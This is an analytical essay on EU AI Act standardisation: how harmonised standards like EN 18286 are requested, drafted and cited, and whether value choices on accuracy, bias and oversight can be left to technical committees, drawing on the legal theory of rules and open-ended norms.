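# Can value-laden AI requirements be delegated to technical specifications?

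## How EU law turns AI requirements into technical standards

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but many of its provisions apply only from later dates. The Act bans a short list of practices and applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, recruitment, grading students or scoring loan applicants. Lawyers often call the Annex III group stand-alone systems.

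The provider, meaning the company or body that develops such a system and places it on the market under its own name, must meet requirements that the legislature worded in general terms. It must reduce risks until those that remain are "acceptable" (Article 9), examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination (Article 10), and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14). The Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk or tolerable bias. Technical standards are to supply the detail. These documents set out requirements, methods and tests, and two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, draft them at the request of the European Commission. A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Since the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, there has been dispute over how much of such a requirement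 engineers can turn into a test and how much is a choice that only legislators and courts may make.

### The New Approach of 1985

The method is much older than the AI Act. Until the mid-1980s, the European Communities harmonised product law by writing technical detail into the directives themselves. Ministers had to agree unanimously, often on one type of product at a time, and the talks could take years. In May 1985 the Council of ministers adopted a resolution on a "new approach to technical harmonisation and standards". From then on, directives were to contain only essential requirements, such as that a toy must not endanger children who play with it, and the European standards bodies were to supply the technical detail. Their standards remained voluntary, but national authorities had to presume that a product made to those standards met the essential requirements. A manufacturer who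 preferred another design had to prove that it met them.

This arrangement relies on being able to split a requirement into an aim, which the legislature sets, and the means of achieving it, which engineers know better. The split mostly works for products such as pressure vessels and lifts. In 2008 the EU renewed the system as the New Legislative Framework, which added common rules on accreditation and conformity assessment. Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 now governs how the Commission requests standards and how it gives them legal effect.

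The EU could have regulated AI without using the product-safety model. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the AI Act departed from digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, which do not follow that model. As a result, a recruitment tool reaches the European market through a process that legislators first designed for toys and machines.

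### One requirement, from request to presumption

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for ensuring that their systems comply. Article 17 is the best example because its standard, EN 18286, is the only one so far to have completed the whole process.

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request. It issued the first one for AI, C(2023)3215, in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and by then the final Act differed from the proposal. The Commission therefore replaced the request with C(2025)3871, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*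 (2025). The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision, and CEN and CENELEC missed it too.

The second request covers ten subjects, with quality management as the ninth. In it the Commission asks for specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance and, "where applicable", "objectively verifiable criteria" for checking it. The request adds little substance to the Act. Its specific instructions on human oversight are two sentences long and require the standards to contain specifications for oversight that cover every element of Article 14. In a general passage, the Commission says there will be special oversight requirements for particular sectors, but the section on oversight contains none. The Commission went further on accuracy, requiring the standards to ensure an "appropriate level" and to oblige providers to select, declare and measure their own metrics, but it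 did not specify a level. The drafters must therefore decide how much oversight or accuracy is enough where the Act leaves this open.

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial Intelligence*). Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors and observers but do not draft the standards, according to the Commission's guidance on AI standards. Outsiders can see only part of this work, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

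When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry, in which the national bodies collect comments in their own countries. The quality management standard entered this stage as prEN 18286 (the "pr" marks a draft) on 30 October 2025 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18286*, 2026). The enquiry closed at the beginning of 2026. JTC 21 worked through the comments, the draft passed a review of its fitness as a harmonised standard, and the national bodies then held their formal vote (CEN-CENELEC, *European standards supporting the AI Act*). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026) and had published it by the end of that month (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026).

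A standard published by the standards bodies gains special force under the Act only once the Commission cites it. The Commission first assesses whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. To help with this assessment, every harmonised standard includes an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to provisions of the Act and lists the requirements it leaves out or covers only in part. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 with Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. This was almost three years and five months after the first request.

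Under Article 40, a system built to a cited standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements, but only to the extent that the standard covers them. An authority that doubts the system's conformity must disprove it, which the European Commission describes as a shift in the burden of proof.

The protection that EN 18286, the first cited standard, gives a provider on Article 17 is less certain than the general account suggests. Article 40(1) ties the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a passage to Article 40(2) that mentions a presumption for both sections, but it left Article 40(1) unchanged. The standards on risk, data and oversight will not have this problem because they support Articles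 9, 10 and 14, which are in Section 2.

### What "voluntary" means

Harmonised standards are voluntary, whether cited or not. They are one way to meet the essential requirements, which bind everyone. A provider that doesn't follow a standard must describe in detail, in the technical documentation required by Annex IV, which solutions it adopted instead and how they meet the Act. It then has no presumption of conformity if an authority questions its compliance. It must also work out for itself what "acceptable" or "effectively" means for its product and bear the risk that an authority or a court will interpret the word differently, which gives a small company a strong reason to buy the standard.

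How much the choice matters depends on who checks the system before it goes on sale. Under Article 43, providers of stand-alone systems in every Annex III area except biometrics assess their own compliance. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the essential requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. No outside body takes part, whether or not the provider has used harmonised standards. In recital 125, the legislature reasoned that outside assessment should stay limited, at least at first, because professional certifiers have their experience in product safety and the risks of stand-alone AI are of a different kind. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to the other areas by delegated act. Until then, only the provider checks most stand-alone systems before they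 go on sale, using its own reading of the standard or the Act, and authorities examine them afterwards, if at all.

Biometric systems face stricter rules. Their providers may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical specifications that the Commission itself adopts where standards are missing or inadequate). Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state designates. If neither standards nor common specifications exist when the rules start to apply, these providers cannot self-assess.

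AI in regulated products is assessed under the procedure in the product's own legislation. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The EU legislature kept that option in the amended Article 43(3), but only for manufacturers that have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A manufacturer can choose not to apply them, but it then needs an outside assessment.

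### Requirements that protect rights

Earlier product law dealt almost entirely with physical harm, such as fire, electric shock, crushed fingers and toxic paint, with a few exceptions such as the privacy safeguards for radio equipment. Article 1 of the AI Act aims for a high level of protection of health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, including democracy and the rule of law. If a recruitment tool rejects a woman because of her sex, she has suffered no injury that a test laboratory could detect, and whether the rejection was unlawful may depend on the employer's reasons and alternatives.

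In its 2025 request, the European Commission used the language of both product safety and fundamental rights. In one recital, it praises harmonised standards for protecting "health, safety and the environment", the usual phrase in product law, and does not mention rights. But in the annex, it requires standards that also help to eliminate or minimise risks to fundamental rights, and makes clear that alignment with the product-safety framework must not weaken that aim. CEN and CENELEC must gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection, and report how they ensured that the standards conform to EU law in those fields.

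The standards that support the AI Act use concepts from engineering. Risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, as in the Act itself. The standards must also reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission defines as a stage of technical capability based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. For injuries, engineers have accident statistics and long practice in grading severity. No comparable scale exists for discrimination or the loss of a fair hearing, so the drafters must either create one or leave the grading to each provider.

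### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The European Parliament's timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one standard as cited and the rest as still under development. The numbers of the drafts in the table come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The drafts' titles show which requested subject each one covers. The details on risk management and bias come from CEN-CENELEC.

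| Subject requested | AI Act article | Standard or draft | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry ran to the end of July 2026; in development |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 (datasets); prEN 18283 (bias) | In development; working draft on bias circulated in March 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
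| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | prEN 18281 (computer vision) | In development |
| Robustness | 15(4) | No separate draft in the July list | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission wants the other standards to cover it, especially the one on quality management. The request does not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. For these, the Commission points to a code of practice, which, as the European Parliament notes, gives no presumption of conformity.

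EU legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, naming the late standards among their reasons. The rules for stand-alone systems, the Annex III group, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed to tie the new start to the readiness of the supporting instruments, but Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The legislators also moved machinery out of the group to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

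Because the dates are fixed, the requirements will bind providers whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first of those dates, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it once more if the drafts are late again. A provider without a cited standard or a common specification would then have to apply the general wording of Articles 9 to 15 directly, and the authorities would have to judge the result against the same wording.

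## What makes a requirement value-laden and what it means to delegate it

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to give their high-risk systems an "appropriate level of accuracy". Two engineers can disagree about whether a system meets this requirement without disagreeing about values, because they read "appropriate" differently, lack test results, or have different uses in mind. Their disagreement is about values if they agree on all of this but one of them thinks a missed case is far worse than a false alarm and the other does not.

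### Value-laden, vague, uncertain or dependent on context

A requirement is value-laden if applying it requires weighing interests or rights on which informed people may disagree. The test is whether people who know all the relevant facts and understand the words in the same way can still reach opposite verdicts on the same case without any of them making a mistake. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "normative ambiguity" for a closely related condition, in which those who regulate a risk disagree about which values and priorities are legitimate in assessing it.

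Rewording can cure vagueness, but a precise requirement can still contain a value choice. "Recent training data" is vague because nobody can tell whether three-year-old data qualify. A drafter can fix this by writing "no more than 24 months old", though this makes the requirement somewhat less flexible. A clause that allows a cancer test to miss one case in fifty is already precise, but somebody had to decide that this miss rate was tolerable.

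Technical uncertainty is a lack of knowledge. Engineers may not know how well a face-recognition system works in poor light, but they could find out with more testing. Research on discrimination can explain how biased data lead to biased decisions, but it cannot determine how many wrongful rejections a regulator should accept. Toxicology cannot determine how many illnesses to accept either. In occupational safety, though, Orwat and colleagues point out that regulators can draw on evidence about the exposure at which harm begins. Where harm has a clear starting point, regulators can often set the limit below it and avoid deciding how much harm to accept.

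Some requirements depend on context without being value-laden. A sensor needs a wider temperature range in Lapland than in an office, and a table of climates would be enough to set the range. Tartaro (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation* that the appropriate level of accuracy also varies with the system's purpose and risks. Separate standards for each sector could deal with much of this variation. However, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a few requirements that apply across all sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary.

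Context and values are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Orwat and colleagues give the example of medicine, where missing an illness is usually the worse error, and criminal law, where convicting an innocent person is. The two fields differ in context, but any hospital has to make a value judgment about how many false alarms to accept to find one more sick patient.

### Five choices in the accuracy requirement

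In machine learning, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The Commission's standardisation request uses the word more broadly, to mean a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) examines what it would take to apply the accuracy requirement to an app that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It starts from a real product advertised with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is rare, and if 2 in every 1,000 users had it, an app that always answered "no melanoma" would also be 99.8% accurate.

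A comparison of two invented apps shows where the value choices lie. Each examines 10,000 people, of whom 20 have melanoma.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 18 | 14 |
| Melanomas missed | 2 | 6 |
| Healthy people referred to a dermatologist | 500 | 100 |
| Accuracy (correct answers out of all answers) | 94.98% | 98.94% |
| Recall (melanomas found out of all melanomas) | 90% | 70% |
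| Precision (melanomas out of all referrals) | 3.5% | 12.3% |

The first choice is what to measure. App B wins on accuracy and precision, App A on recall. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a needless referral as equally bad. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss correcting this with a factor, U, for the errors' relative weight. If one missed melanoma counts as much as U needless referrals, App A's errors add up to 2U + 500 and App B's to 6U + 100. App A is better if U is above 100, and App B is better if U is below 100. No experiment can determine the right value of U, and some people reject the calculation because it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

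The provider must also choose how to measure. The test images should represent the people who will use the app, so developers usually draw a sample that preserves the proportions of characteristics such as sex, age and ethnicity. Preserving the proportions of every combination takes a very large dataset. With less data, a developer may get the proportions of women and of Black patients right and still have too few Black women to notice that the app fails them. The developer therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, for which groups the test results will be reliable.

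Somebody then has to set the threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider comparing the app with a doctor, but that leaves open whether to use the average doctor or the best one. They suggest that an app that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up of high-risk patients should outperform the dermatologist, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to perform as well. Every measurement also has a margin of error, so the threshold could apply to the best estimate or to the bottom of the range.

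A fourth choice is how to balance performance against other goods. Higher recall usually means more false alarms, which make patients anxious and take up dermatologists' time. Developers can combine recall and precision into one score, but they must give each a weight, and outsiders may struggle to work out what those weights imply. If developers report the two figures separately, they face the same trade-off when they set a threshold for each.

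The last choice is who bears the errors. The study covers this under its other headings, but it needs a separate decision because two apps can each miss six melanomas, one across the population and the other all in one ethnic group. Annex IV of the Act requires providers to document accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend the system to be used, but it sets no limit on the gap in accuracy between groups.

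Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds "cannot work" for the Act's accuracy requirement. This is plainly right for a single threshold covering both melanoma apps and exam-grading software, but their analysis supports a weaker conclusion for a standard that covers melanoma apps alone. JTC 21, the committee drafting the AI standards, could set a minimum recall for such apps, and laboratories could test it. But the committee would then be deciding how many missed cancers are tolerable. The researchers expect it to avoid such decisions and write mostly procedural clauses, which would leave the choices to providers and ultimately to the authorities.

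### Value choices in the Commission's proposal

In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* (2022), Michael Veale found similar choices in five articles of the Commission's 2021 proposal. For Article 9, he asks which risks a standard would tell providers to look for. The standard might cover only harm to individuals, such as a refused loan, or also the stereotyping of a group. It might require providers to consider how staff change their own work to satisfy the system, or it might put that out of scope.

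Article 10 requires providers to examine the assumptions behind their data, such as that school grades measure achievement or that recorded crimes measure crime. Both measures are imperfect. A standard would have to specify, or leave open, how much evidence such an assumption needs and whether the provider, the customer or the people affected should judge it. Veale calls bias the most visible of the value-laden subjects but warns against treating it as the core of the problem.

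Article 12, on logging, involves value judgments even though it looks purely technical. To monitor whether a system harms the right to good administration, somebody must record enough to judge the administration itself, and Veale feared that the article could become a legal basis for collecting huge amounts of data. The note's questions on Article 14 are how unsure a system must be before its operator sees a warning, and whether 80% confidence would be enough to trigger one. Its questions on Article 15 are whether any performance is too low to be legal, and whether laboratory tests suffice or providers must try their systems in real conditions.

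Not all of these are value questions. How a provider should learn about the places where its customers will use a system is mostly a matter of context. Veale also mentions the lack of mature methods for testing robustness, which is a technical uncertainty. The legislature has since answered some of the questions. The final Article 9 names health, safety and fundamental rights as the interests to protect, and it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Tartaro reports that some scholars find that limit too narrow, but it shows that legislators can make at least some of these choices in the law.

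Veale also describes a dilemma for the drafters. A single standard for all high-risk systems, from tools for judges to the security of telecoms networks, can do little more than repeat the Act, but the more specific the drafters make it, the more value choices they make. Leaving these choices to providers doesn't avoid the problem, because a provider that follows the standard gains the presumption of conformity for whatever it decides.

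### Four things that may be delegated

People may mean any of four things when they say the EU delegates a requirement to standards bodies. The example clauses in this table are invented and again concern a melanoma app.

| What the standards body settles | Example clause | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The method of measurement | Measure recall separately for each skin type, on patients absent from the training data | How high recall must be |
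| The evidence to keep | Keep the test results and the reasons for choosing each metric | Whether the reasons are good ones |
| The procedure for deciding | Before testing, let a panel of dermatologists and patients set the minimum recall | What the panel should decide |
| The decision itself | Recall must reach 95% for every skin type | Nothing about the level of recall |

Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, sorts existing AI standards in a similar way. Governance standards describe processes within a company, such as quality management. Information standards define terms and list metrics and methods without choosing among them. Performance standards select a metric or set a minimum. They are common in product safety, but Gornet found none for AI and thinks it should stay that way. In Gornet's view, an AI standard may give everyone the same definitions and methods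 for measuring fairness, but should not choose the right definition for a use, set a tolerable level of unfairness, or fix the trade-off between fairness and performance.

The division is useful, but the first three things also involve values. A method that measures recall for each skin type protects people whose results an overall average would hide. The choice of method can matter as much as the limit, which is why a dispute over how to measure cigarette emissions reached the EU's Court of Justice. A rule on evidence determines what an injured person can later prove, and a rule on procedure determines who has a say. Still, an authority that disagrees with a provider's decision can use the measurements and records to challenge it. If the standard contains the decision, the authority has to challenge the standard as well.

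### The argument against delegation

The case against leaving value-laden requirements to technical standards has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can apply the requirement without making a value choice.
2. Whoever writes a measurable clause makes that choice for everyone who follows it.
3. Standards bodies have no authority to make it.
4. Therefore, legislators cannot delegate the whole requirement to them.

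A defender of standardisation can reply to premise 1 that today's disagreements come from a young technology and will shrink as testing improves. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) is similarly optimistic. It holds that risk management and reproducible checks can give providers and assessors stable evidence of conformity even while knowledge of models and data is uncertain. Such evidence would help, but the two apps above differ in value even though every number about them is known. Researchers could measure how common such cases are by giving the same complete file on a system to engineers, lawyers and people the system affects, and asking each whether the system complies. Agreement would count against the premise, and a split between those who profit from the system and those who bear its risks would support it. Neither Veale nor Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues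 ran such an experiment. They reason from the wording of the law and from examples, which shows that value choices exist but not how often people would disagree about them.

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that standards are voluntary. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the binding provisions on fundamental rights remain in force and should in theory be enough to take an offending provider to court. But Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards are less voluntary than the Commission maintains, because following one is cheaper and safer than designing another solution. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes too far in treating decision-making authority as passing "entirely" to the standards bodies,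 since a public authority can still rebut the presumption of conformity.

How far the premise holds in practice will depend on how many providers depart from a cited threshold and how often authorities succeed against providers who keep to it. Nobody can collect these figures until the rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

Premise 2 also has a gap, because it covers only measurable clauses. If JTC 21 writes procedural clauses instead, Orwat and colleagues argue, the final decision falls to providers, which are mostly private companies and will weigh other people's rights against their own profits. A court that tests whether an interference with a right is proportionate asks instead whether it serves a public interest. Procedural clauses protect the drafters from the charge of making policy, but they give the decision to providers, who have a more direct interest in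 the result.

The third premise concerns authority. Orwat and colleagues describe standards bodies as unrepresentative, subject to too little democratic control and less open than a legislature. Ho-Dac, a volunteer expert on the French standardisation committee for AI, largely agrees that these bodies lack the competence to regulate fundamental rights, but argues that they don't have to. She thinks a standard should reflect fundamental rights, for instance by giving providers methods to anticipate harm, without implementing those rights or balancing them against each other. Her argument supports delegating methods and procedures, but it does not rebut the premise.

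A more direct objection is that the standards bodies' authority comes from public institutions. Elected legislators wrote Article 40, and the Commission requests each standard, assesses it and decides whether to cite it. Legislators also struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly, a problem that *Regulatory Markets* (2023) calls a "technical deficit" and sets alongside the democratic deficit of relying on industry. The objection is convincing only if the Commission examines what it approves. The best evidence would be its assessments of drafts, particularly whether it ever refuses a standard because a threshold protects people too little. Whether EU law allows this delegation at all is a legal question for the courts.

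The most serious challenge applies to the whole argument. All engineering standards contain value choices. The required strength of a lift cable reflects a judgement about how much money to spend on preventing a rare death, and the minimum size of a toy's parts reflects a judgement about whose children to protect and how well. Hardly anyone thinks parliaments should settle these numbers. If the three premises disqualify AI standards, they seem to disqualify forty years of European product law too.

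Defenders of the argument can point to real differences. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), citing the Joint Research Centre, describes the integration of fundamental rights as unique among the standards of this product-safety system. Gornet compares a limit for fire resistance with one for fairness. Both protect a right, since fire safety protects life, but a judge is unlikely to see the fire standard as interference in judicial work. A fairness threshold would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, which is for legislators and judges to decide. The buyer of an AI system also may not share the interests of the people it puts at risk. A lift's buyer and its passengers all want it not to fall, but an employer that buys a recruitment tool may be content with errors that harm only the applicants it rejects.

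These replies save only a narrower version of the argument. A value choice cannot by itself rule out delegation, because that would also rule out delegating the requirements for lifts. Whether delegation is acceptable depends on how far people disagree about the choice, whether it limits somebody's rights, and whether those who bear the risk have any influence over it. By these criteria, delegating some parts of the AI Act's requirements, such as the format of a log file, is no more troubling than delegating a cable test. The comments that national standards bodies collect on each draft could show which parts are more troubling. A draft resembles a lift standard if manufacturers, trade unions and patient groups argue mainly about how to run a test, but not if they argue about how many people a system may wrongly reject.

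## What precise rules gain and lose compared with open-ended norms

A standards committee that disagrees about how many people a system may wrongly reject can write a number into its draft or leave the number to whoever applies the text. Legislators have a similar choice. They can set a speed limit, which is a rule because they fix its content before anyone drives, or impose a duty to drive with reasonable care, which is an open-ended norm because a court decides after the accident what the duty required. In a technical standard, a measurable clause works like a rule, while a procedural clause is closer to "reasonable care", except that the provider decides what it requires instead of a judge.

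American legal scholars have closely studied the choice between precise rules and open-ended norms, which they call "standards". Schlag's *Rules and Standards* (1985) and Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) both use the word in this sense, which is unrelated to technical standards.

### Certainty and its price

In its purest form, a rule requires an official to respond in a fixed way when certain easily recognised facts are present. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, gives the example of a law that sets the age of legal capacity. An open-ended norm refers directly to a purpose of the law, such as fairness or due care. The judge must find out what happened and then assess it against that purpose.

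Lawyers have long credited rules with two benefits. People can plan because they know in advance when the state will intervene, and officials find it harder to hide bias or corruption behind a judgment call. Under a clear accuracy threshold, a provider would know what a system had to achieve before investing in it. An authority would also find it hard to conceal that it had treated a foreign company more harshly than a domestic one with the same test results.

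The disadvantage of a precise rule is that it fits its purpose imperfectly. In Kennedy's example, a law denies legal capacity to everyone under 21 because immature people lack free will. The law will catch some mature 19-year-olds (over-inclusion) and miss some immature 25-year-olds (under-inclusion). Officials must treat the mature 19-year-old as incapable even when they can see that this is wrong. A legislature that adopts the rule has decided that such mistakes are less serious than the uncertainty and bias of having officials judge each person's free will.

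A clause requiring melanoma apps to find 95% of melanomas would be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. It would count against an app that finds 90%, even in a region without dermatologists where nobody else would look for these cancers. It would accept an app that finds 96%, even if the few melanomas it misses are all fast-growing.

Narrower rules fit individual cases better, but Kennedy points out that they create disputes about which rule applies. If the law sets different ages for voting, driving, marrying and signing contracts, there are more borderline cases. Separate AI standards for each sector would have the same drawback. A tool that selects apprentices for a vocational school could fall under a standard for recruitment or one for education, and its provider would have an incentive to choose the more lenient one.

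### Three ways to retire a pilot

In 1959 American aviation regulators barred commercial pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) compares this rule with two invented alternatives on three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a clear and accepted meaning among the people it addresses, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted. In this example, the policymaker wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement.

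| Who must stop flying | Transparent? | Accessible? | Congruent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone over 60 | Yes | Yes | Poorly: it grounds safe older pilots and may let unsafe younger ones fly |
| Anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident | No | Doubtful: the text is short, but judging the risk may take many inquiries | Only if people understand "unreasonable" as the policymaker did |
| Anyone whose age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other values match an entry in a set of tables | Yes | No | Possibly well |

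Precise rules can be complex, as the tables show. Kaplow likewise separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. The birthday and the tables are both rules because the policymaker fixes their content in advance, but the tables are far more complex.

Diver also tries mixtures of the three and finds that each has one of the same problems. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots is vague. An exception for those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of factors to "unreasonable risk", such as age, alertness and experience, helps little unless the rule specifies how much each factor counts.

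Drafters of AI standards can easily fall back on lists of factors to consider. A clause might require providers to consider the severity of errors, the number of people affected and the state of the art. Two providers could follow this clause faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same system, even though the clause looks like technical detail.

Diver suggests an experiment to measure how precise a text is. Researchers would ask a random sample of the people it addresses to apply it to hypothetical cases. The share of respondents who agreed with each other would measure transparency, the share who gave the answer the rulemaker wanted would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. Diver warns that these measures are expensive and imperfect, but JTC 21 could learn from running the experiment on its drafts. If engineers all gave the same answers, the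 text would be clear, though it might still protect people badly. For a value-laden requirement, congruence would be very hard to measure, because the legislators who wrote "appropriate" or "acceptable" did not list the answers they wanted.

### Why committees prefer vague wording

Writing a precise rule takes both information and agreement. According to Diver, precision makes conflicts of values more visible, so agreement becomes harder as the number of participants grows and their values diverge. Committees will therefore probably favour formulas like "unreasonable risk", which require them to agree on less. Diver expects this tendency to be especially strong if fewer people work out the details later.

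JTC 21 meets all these conditions. It works by consensus, and its participants include companies, trade unions and consumer organisations. If it writes procedural clauses, each system's provider will work out the details alone. Diver's theory thus supports the prediction of Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues that the committee will avoid setting thresholds, without assuming that anyone wants to evade responsibility.

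This prediction is deduced from incentives, and the evidence from JTC 21 is still thin. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that its officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and found that the level of detail of the technical requirements was one of the main problems. That fits the prediction, but the Commission did not specify whether the drafts had too little detail or too much. Successive versions of the same clause would be better evidence. If thresholds appeared in early drafts and vanished as more groups commented, that would support Diver. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents internal.

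### When a rule is worth its cost

Rules take more work to write than open-ended norms but less to use, and Kaplow bases an economic comparison on this difference. Whoever writes a rule has to work out in advance what the law should require. With an open-ended norm, people do this work each time they try to predict what the norm demands, and judges do it again when they decide a case. The more often a norm applies, the more effort is saved by doing this work once, at the start.

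In a simple version of the comparison, let D be the cost of drafting, A the cost of each application and n the number of applications. Either form then costs D + A × n in total. The rule is cheaper when

n > (D of the rule − D of the open-ended norm) ÷ (A of the open-ended norm − A of the rule).

In an invented example, a precise rule costs €1,000,000 to draft and €100 per application, while an open-ended norm costs €100,000 to draft and €1,100 per application. An application is each time a provider, an authority or a court works out what the rule or norm requires of one system. The rule costs €900,000 more to draft but saves €1,000 per application, so it becomes cheaper overall after 900 applications.

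This assumes that the rule is never over-inclusive or under-inclusive. If these errors cause an average of €800 in harm per application, the rule saves only €200 each time, and the break-even point rises to 4,500 applications.

| Applications | Rule without errors | Rule with errors | Open-ended norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | €1,050,000 | €1,450,000 | €650,000 |
| 900 | €1,090,000 | €1,810,000 | €1,090,000 |
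| 2,000 | €1,200,000 | €2,800,000 | €2,300,000 |
| 4,500 | €1,450,000 | €5,050,000 | €5,050,000 |

People who apply open-ended norms make mistakes too. As Diver puts it, a more transparent rule may replace errors of application with errors of specification. The €800 must therefore be the cost of the rule's errors minus the cost of officials' misjudgments under the open-ended norm. If those misjudgments cost €300 per application, the rule's own errors would have to cost €1,100.

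An open-ended norm can also become easier to apply over time. Kennedy observes that when a court applies one to particular facts, the decision often creates a narrow rule for similar cases, and these rules gradually cover more of the area. This may happen slowly under the AI Act, because most providers of stand-alone systems assess their own compliance. Much of the interpretation will therefore take place inside companies, where competitors and courts cannot learn from it.

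The calculation is useful for matters such as the format of a log file. Many systems need one, a poor format does limited harm, and few people care which format the drafters choose as long as everyone uses the same one. The calculation is much less useful for deciding whether JTC 21 should set a tolerable rate of wrongful rejections.

One reason is that the formula does not account for who writes the rule, so the totals are the same whether it is Parliament, the Commission or a committee of engineers. If anything, the comparison favours the committee, which probably has the lowest drafting costs because it already has the technical knowledge. Drafting costs have no bearing on whether the committee has the authority to write the rule.

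The totals also combine costs that fall on different people. Members of the standards bodies pay for drafting a rule, and providers pay for applying it in most cases, but errors harm the job applicants who are wrongly rejected or the patients whose illnesses are missed. A rule can have the lowest total because it saves providers money, even though it leads to more errors that harm applicants.

The comparison also depends on the monetary value assigned to the harm. Suppose one application in ten leads to an unfair rejection. If each rejection counts as a loss of €8,000, the average error cost is the €800 used above. At €9,000 it is €900, and the break-even point doubles to 9,000 applications. At €10,000 the errors cancel out the saving, and the rule never becomes cheaper than the open-ended norm, however often it applies. No market sets a price for being refused a job because of one's sex,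 so people who disagree about that price will disagree about which form of law is efficient.

Sixteen years before Kaplow's article, Kennedy rejected the idea that choosing between precise rules and open-ended norms is a neutral calculation. In Kennedy's account, people who favour strict rules tend to hold an individualist view of what we owe each other, while those who favour open-ended norms tend towards altruism. Kennedy was writing about private law, mainly contracts, and the pattern has exceptions. A civil rights group, for example, may well want an outright ban, which is a strict rule. Still, a provider that demands a clear threshold and a trade union that opposes it may disagree not only about cost but also about whether a company that meets the threshold still owes something to the people its system harms.

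### Passing the test and missing the aim

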